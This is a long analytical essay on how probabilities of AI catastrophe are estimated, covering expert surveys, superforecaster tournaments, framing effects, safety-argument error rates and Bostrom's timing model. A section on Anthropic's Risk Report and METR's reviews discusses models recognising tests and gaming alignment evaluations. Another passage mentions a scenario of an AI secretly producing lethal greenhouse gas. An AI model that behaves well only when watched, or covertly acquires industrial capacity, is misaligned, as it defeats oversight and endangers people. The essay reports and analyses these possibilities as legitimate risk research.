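Another group of experts gave far more alarming answers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their 50-death event, if it happens at all by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about 16%. At face value, then, LEAP's experts gave a disaster with 50 deaths a lower chance than the other group gave one that could kill millions.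 Part of the gap may be wording, since an AI system could gain a dangerous capability without harming anyone. But quoting either figure as what "the experts" believe would be unwise.

### The panel on benefits

The panel's forecasts of benefits are large but well short of utopia. It expects US life expectancy, now 79, to rise by six years by 2100 if AI progress is slow and by sixteen if it is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Developing economies gain less, with growth rising from 4.4% in 2025 to a forecast of close to 6% in 2050. Some forecasters thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off poorer countries'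 usual route out of poverty.

The 5% figure applies only to the rapid scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of the US economy whose respondents included 69 leading economists, also collected forecasts that weren't tied to any scenario. In those, the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, only modestly above official projections.

Forecasters don't expect AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Asked to rate their lives from 0 to 10, people around the world gave an average of 5.44 in 2025. Most groups of forecasters expected about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, whether AI progress was fast or slow. They noted that a financial crisis and a pandemic had hardly moved the figure. If this average measures utility well, much of the extra wealth adds very little utility. The extra years of life still count, because the average doesn't measure how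 long people live. People's choices also suggest they get more from AI than the ratings would show. The median expert thought American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to go without AI for a month in 2026.

The two sets of forecasts are hard to weigh against each other because the institute asked how likely extreme dangers were, but mostly asked how large a benefit to expect. A median gain is far below the best case. A cure for ageing, for example, would push life expectancy far beyond 95. The growth forecasts are an exception because they include the chance of an extremely good outcome. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050.

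Moving from slow to rapid AI progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2100. At 800 million deaths, that is an expected loss of 64 million lives. Rapid progress also prevents 1.15 million deaths from three diseases in 2050, and at that rate it would take 56 years to prevent 64 million. The harm and the benefit are therefore about the same size on these two measures. But this rough comparison leaves out heart disease, cancer and everything else that might add ten years to life expectancy, as well as the possibility that the catastrophe kills everyone.

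### What a conditional forecast can't tell a government

The experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% if AI advances quickly and 2% if it advances slowly, but they were imagining two worlds that may differ in many ways besides the speed of AI. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be hard, in which case it would probably also be less dangerous. If a government slowed it by law, the technology would be just as powerful once it arrived, and other countries might get there first, but the delay might also allow time for safeguards. Slowing AI down deliberately could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on the risk than the difference between the two columns.

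Combining the two columns into a single probability also requires the chance that progress will be rapid. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and equally likely, the risk by 2100 would be about 6%. If rapid progress had a 90% chance, the risk would be about 9%. LEAP's question about scenarios asked forecasters to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, which is different from asking how probable each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

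### Experts against superforecasters

LEAP's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 can't be tested for decades. The best evidence on whether to trust such numbers comes from an older project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament brought specialists and superforecasters together for four months and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

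The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, the figures were 12% and 2%. The group of AI experts was small, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey of AI researchers described earlier, gives an uncertainty range of 0.49% to 10% around their 3% median.

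Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, gives reasons to trust each group in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but they earned it on short-term geopolitical questions in fairly normal times. Experts may understand a fast-changing technology better. But there is very little research on how well anyone forecasts events this unlikely, and Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. The tournament may also have missed some of the more extreme members of each group. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours on it, and three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

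By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on particular benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and AI did better on all four than most forecasters had thought likely. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

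| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer, though still far off. This isn't a strong reason to trust their 3% more, because they may just expect fast change in general rather than understand AI better. The same check found that forecasters had expected too much from climate technology, and there the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups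 were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving trends or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, the forecasters' record is modest, and anyone relying on it should know that.

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Karger had expected this a year earlier, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Scoring those forecasts in 2024 therefore couldn't show who was right about extinction.

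The check weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low risk estimate. If they expected little danger partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise their estimates, since LEAP's experts think rapid progress is about five times as dangerous as slow progress. The tournament results don't show how much of their optimism depended on slow progress, and some of them may have expected powerful AI to be safe anyway.

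### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The public's estimates in the tournament depended heavily on how the question was asked. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

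The first answer is 600,000 times the second. That gap is too large to come from ordinary disagreement about AI, and it is much larger than the effect of the starting figures in the causes-of-death study discussed earlier.

The experiment can't show what caused the gap, because the researchers both replaced percentages with odds and added examples. Most of the effect could come from the format, since people rarely use percentages below 1 in daily life, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. It could also come from the examples, which included the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. To separate the two, researchers would need to show some people the same examples written as percentages, and ask others for odds after examples of fairly common events.

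The blogger titotal, a critic of such estimates, points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that percentages may push people above 1%, just as odds push them far below it. At least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by a huge factor, and perhaps both are.

This experiment tested members of the public, so it is not direct evidence about experts. There is good reason to expect a smaller effect among experts on AI risk, who have usually thought about the question before and may already have a number in mind, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Repeating the experiment with experts would be inexpensive, and few other studies could do as much to show whether their percentages mean anything.

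Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, doubts that this problem explains her respondents' typical answer of 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She knows of only one experiment that has shown the effect. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

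Her first argument works against careless rounding but is weaker against another error that titotal describes. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so may answer 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. This person is using 5% to mean "I don't know" rather than rounding up a tiny number. Grace's evidence from people who have thought more about AI is better, although some of them may have started thinking about it because they were worried.

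### Researchers who take both extremes seriously

Grace's survey is still the best evidence that many people who build AI give non-negligible probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. It ran in October 2023, before much of the progress that surprised the tournament's forecasters, and appeared in a journal two years later, so it is otherwise mostly of historical interest.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey in which 2,778 respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 10% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group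 gave at least a 5% chance to the worst outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the best.

The people usually cast as opponents in this debate therefore share many beliefs, but respondents disagreed about what to do. When asked which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. Two researchers can both accept a 5% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

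Respondents to the survey also seem not to have treated the probabilities very carefully. Separate groups answered the three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the question with no restrictions should have produced the highest answers. But 47% of people gave at least a 10% chance when the question was unrestricted, and 51% did when it covered only catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but consistent answers would have been lower for the narrower question. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster at least as believable, as it did for the forecasters who considered an invasion of Poland.

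Critics have mostly attacked the survey's framing and its choice of respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some questions told people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction might happen.

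Dietterich's point about careful analysis seems right, since a probability that someone produces in a few minutes is at best a summary of their impressions. The suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey has much less support. The 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias, but the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

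### A survey of people who work on the risk

Self-selection is a much bigger problem in a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Before the summit, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest was the same as the typical AI researcher's answer in 2023.

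People who think the risk is tiny seldom devote their careers to it or get invited to summits about it, as the organisers acknowledged. Another selection effect is harder to see: people who find the whole idea silly often refuse to give a number, so surveys miss them.

Selection explains why the median is high but doesn't show that it is wrong. Doctors who specialise in a disease also worry about it more than other people do, partly because they know more about it. The 25% is useful as a description of what committed people believe, but it isn't a typical expert view. It also isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the question respondents answered covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

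### Why averaging doesn't solve the problem

When forecasts differ this much, averaging them sometimes cancels out their errors. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extension of the trend.

*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows how averaging expert forecasts can fail. A point forecast is a single number for an unknown quantity, such as the cost of a project. In a large collection of expert forecasts with known outcomes, Cooke found that the errors were fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The average of such forecasts may never stabilize, because occasionally a new forecast is extreme enough to change it greatly. Adding more experts then makes the result worse, because it increases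 the chance of including an extreme error. Cooke recommends asking each expert for a range of values with probabilities attached, and combining those instead. Adding experts then improves the result, and giving more weight to those who have been accurate in the past improves it further.

This applies most directly to forecasts such as growth in 2050 or cybercrime losses in 2031. LEAP partly followed Cooke's advice by asking for the chance of 10% growth as well as a middle estimate. A P(doom) is already a probability, so it can't exceed 100% and no single answer can drag an average to infinity. But one high answer can still dominate an average of tiny probabilities. Suppose nine people put a risk at one in a million and one person puts it at 10%. The mean is about 1%, almost all of it from that one person. The median is one in a million, and the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude,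 is about 3 in a million.

None of these is the correct summary in every case. The median discards the group's most important information if the tenth person knows something the others don't, but the mean is wrong by a factor of 10,000 if that person has misread the question. Anyone who quotes a single figure for what forecasters believe should say how they combined the answers, and preferably show the spread.

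### Whether policymakers should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on these probabilities. They regard a forecaster's figure as a feeling expressed as a number, because there are no past cases or settled theory to base it on. In their view, its precision makes it look more reliable than it is. They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 3% risk is not such a reason.

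They don't accept a good forecasting record as a substitute, because it reveals little about skill with rare events. For example, one common scoring method penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a one-in-a-million event will almost certainly lose only 0.0001 points, a negligible penalty. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent score.

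Researchers could catch that exaggeration with enough questions. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would happen, so seeing none would suggest that the 1% forecasts were too high. Testing forecasts of 0.01% the same way would take about 30,000 questions. A forecaster who passed would still have shown skill only on questions that someone could score.

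Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it is already a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the stated guesses are reliable, and suggests treating them more as a reason for urgent study than as figures to act on. titotal accepts part of this but thinks a made-up probability of extinction is more likely to confuse people than to inform them. If someone makes up a number for the population of Tanzania, the error is limited because everyone knows the answer is less than a few billion. Nothing similar limits the error in a made-up probability of extinction.

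Grace is right that a decision implies something about probability, but it implies less than it might seem. In the worked example with invented numbers, a government that chose delay would be committed only to believing that the risk is between 2.1% and 57%, and only if it accepted those payoffs and wanted the highest expected value. A government that chose delay out of general caution wouldn't be committed to any probability. So it is possible to act without a P(doom), as long as the choice is sound at every plausible probability.

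Both sides can use that test. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security is an obvious candidate, since the panel expects criminals to steal billions of dollars more if AI progress is rapid. Karger similarly advises anyone using his tournament's results to run their calculation with both 0.3% and 3%, and to be confident in the answer only if it stays the same.

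Some of the most important decisions fail the test. With the payoffs in the worked example, a government that believed the superforecasters' 0.38% would build the technology now, while one that believed the AI experts' 3% would delay. Delaying loses about 16 points if the superforecasters are right, and building now loses about 9 if the experts are right. The two groups still disagreed after four months of paid argument, so a government facing a choice like this can't wait for them to agree.

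## Why a very small estimate may only reflect an untested model

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% were both personal judgements. For some other technologies, scientists have calculated the chance of disaster from physical theory, and their answers have been far smaller, sometimes one in a billion or less. If a government could trust such a number, almost any benefit would justify the risk. But the number is right only if the calculation is right, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in a long argument is usually much higher than one in a billion.

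### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let A mean "the safety argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(disaster | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The report can allow for doubts about particular steps, but it can't fully allow for the whole argument being wrong, because that allowance would be part of the same argument.

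Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Suppose also that their argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 100 in a billion. The total is about 101 in a billion, roughly a hundred times the physicists' figure. Refining their calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

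The table shows how the total changes with the two added numbers when the stated risk is one in a billion.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 million |

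A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the physicists thought. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by much more, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For a risk already put at 10%, an extra 1 in 10 million makes no practical difference.

### How often careful people get it wrong

If anything, the 1-in-1,000 figure for flawed arguments is too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the same scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time.

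An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, as nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within.

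Nuclear weapons researchers made one calculation that proved right and another that proved wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and the first bomb test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. In March 1954 designers from Los Alamos, the laboratory which had also designed the first bomb, expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that their model had left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

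The physicists in both cases were first-rate and knew what was at stake, so an outsider could not have used either fact to decide which calculation to trust. The size of the safety margin is a better guide. An error of two to four times, like the one at Castle Bravo, is harmless with a hundredfold margin but could be fatal with a twofold one.

### The collider safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could, if stable and negatively charged, attract atomic nuclei and convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. However, strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would fly off at great speed,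 while those made in a collider might move slowly enough to do damage. One team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. The team concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

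This argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, more than a million times the stated risk.

In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that different versions of the safety papers misstated the probabilities, perhaps through misprints. He also objected that such a bound is less reassuring when translated into expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, a bound of 2 in a billion per year allows up to 13 expected deaths a year.

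In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem with the original argument. The Earth's survival, like humanity's, is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age instead. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original one.

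The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful machine near Geneva, was better built. The main worry was microscopic black holes, which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed in 2008 with three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge either, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done their damage. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

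A second argument helps most when it doesn't share assumptions with the first. In the worked example, each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 910 million. If a tenth of the flaws that would invalidate the first argument would also invalidate the second, the total risk is 1 in 91 million, ten times higher.

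Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument can support a number that small. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the physicists had missed something, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if they had, the risk would be 10^-12, which is 10^28 times larger. The evidence can establish only that the risk is very small, which would still be true at 10^-12.

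### What to assume if the argument fails

The chance of disaster if the argument is wrong is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Sometimes a rival estimate from well-informed people can provide it. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* accident they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

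By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been correct, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been.

Colliders have no comparable record, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified a number that low, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

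They were right to ask for a justification, but their case is weaker here than elsewhere, because most flawed safety arguments still have a true conclusion. Neither Kent's misprints nor Tegmark and Bostrom's correction changed the conclusion that the collider was safe. The chance that an argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is flawed must therefore refer to the same kind of flaw. If every slip counts, the chance of a flaw is high, but the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be very low. Combining an error rate from studies of rounding mistakes with the chance of disaster from a complete misunderstanding of gravity makes the risk look far larger than either kind of flaw would justify.

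If the numbers needed no justification, anyone could multiply 1% by 1% and claim a 1-in-10,000 chance that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The strangelet was different because physicists had described how a collider might make one, and there was no comparable account of how leaving the collider off could be dangerous. The formula therefore applies when there is a specific mechanism for disaster on only one side of the choice, and even then each number needs a reason.

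Their own argument could be wrong too, as they point out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and a report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Confident promises and confident doom

The formula also applies to very high probabilities, but here doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of AI causing human extinction. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total risk is 81%. The chance of survival rises from 1% to 19%. On the same assumptions, a claimed 99% chance that AI will cure ageing would also fall to 81%.

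Price asks whether people who dismiss the danger from AI have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. The question is a good one for confident pessimists too. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 critique in Breakthrough Journal, discusses a RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The critics ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. Their objection could lower the estimate for the gas or raise the one for the warheads. Either way, both of RAND's conclusions depended on an assumption about what an AI could manufacture.

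Most estimates of AI risk are too high for the formula to change them much, but it matters more for the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million. Someone with even a 10% chance of being wrong about how AI works could defend that figure only by believing that the risk, if they were wrong, was below 1 in 3 million. Few people could give a reason for believing that, so the figure is very hard to defend as a considered estimate. This doesn't show that the public's other answer, 2%, is right.

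### An AI company's case that its models are safe

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend, as "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, which is close to claiming that the argument itself is sound. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave well only because they recognise a test, several of the claims could fail together, so the eight claims give less protection than eight independent arguments would.

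Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

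These judgements are compatible. The reviewers agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the formula's terms, they thought the argument for alignment might well be wrong, but that a catastrophe was unlikely even so. A "low" rating that depends on weak models can quickly become outdated as models improve. Suppose the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed and a flaw would bring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The second term is then 0.03%. If more capable models raised the 0.1% to 5%, the second term would rise fifty-fold to 1.5%, even if the argument for alignment were just as good.

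The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests of the model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the newer models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

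Nobody yet knows how often safety arguments of this kind are wrong. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

### Building estimates from scenarios

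A safety argument can also fail because the people making it never thought of the disaster that happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this problem for AI. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process repeats with new stories.

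This approach follows an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it and the wind direction.

The simplest model adds up the losses from all the disasters in a given period. If a type of disaster happens once a century on average and costs $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to go on, the underwriters have to use their own judgement to estimate how often each disaster would happen and how much it would cost, and the writers have to imagine which disasters to list.

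Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than relying only on disasters that have already occurred. Many risk assessments fail to meet even this standard, which is low for a technology whose worst outcomes have no precedent. The process would also open the underwriters' assumptions to criticism, since each probability would be tied to a specific story. An underwriter who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion would still have to allow for the chance that the estimate was wrong.

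## Comparing life-years: Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Whether to accept the risk from AI depends on how large it is, what people would gain if things went well, and what they would lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures all three in years of life. He leaves superintelligence undefined, but the term usually means AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. He concludes that people alive today would often do better to accept a high risk of extinction than to give up superintelligence, or even to delay it for long.

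Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive have only a few decades left.

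Bostrom's analysis takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later, which makes extinction far worse. Bostrom thinks it is worth knowing what follows from the person-affecting view, but he doesn't claim that it is correct.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine would stop ageing and everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

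Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives (1 - x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 - x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

The general condition uses death rates. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is then better when:

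x < 1 - (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The table shows the break-even risk for different best cases.

| Remaining life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 years | 20% | 60% | 92% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's. He doesn't consider a ten-year gain, so the last row is a new calculation with his formula. Ten years is the difference between the expert panel's forecasts of US life expectancy in 2100 under slow and rapid AI progress. Those forecasts aren't about the remaining years of people now alive, so ten years is only a rough estimate of what they would gain. But the 97% clearly depends on the assumption that success would end ageing.

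The panel's median forecast also leaves out the chance of a much better outcome. Someone might think success has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years and a 99% chance of bringing 50. The average is 63.5 years, which raises the break-even risk from 20% to 37%. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years, the break-even risk is 78%. By this standard, someone who thinks an end to ageing is unlikely can still accept a very high risk.

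### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, adding the option to delay cut the acceptable risk from 9.1% to 2.1%, and the option has a similar effect here.

In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year while they wait, and safety research cuts the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed share each year. If the risk today is p and research reduces it at a continuous rate r, the risk after t years is p × e^(-rt). A cut of 10% a year corresponds to an r of 0.105. The expected years of life from launching at time t are:

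(1 - e^(-m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(-m0 × t) × (1 - p × e^(-rt)) / m1

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no higher than:

(m0 - m1) / (m0 + r)

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and this threshold is again 97%. Faster safety progress lowers the threshold, because each year of waiting then removes more risk. The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

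| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
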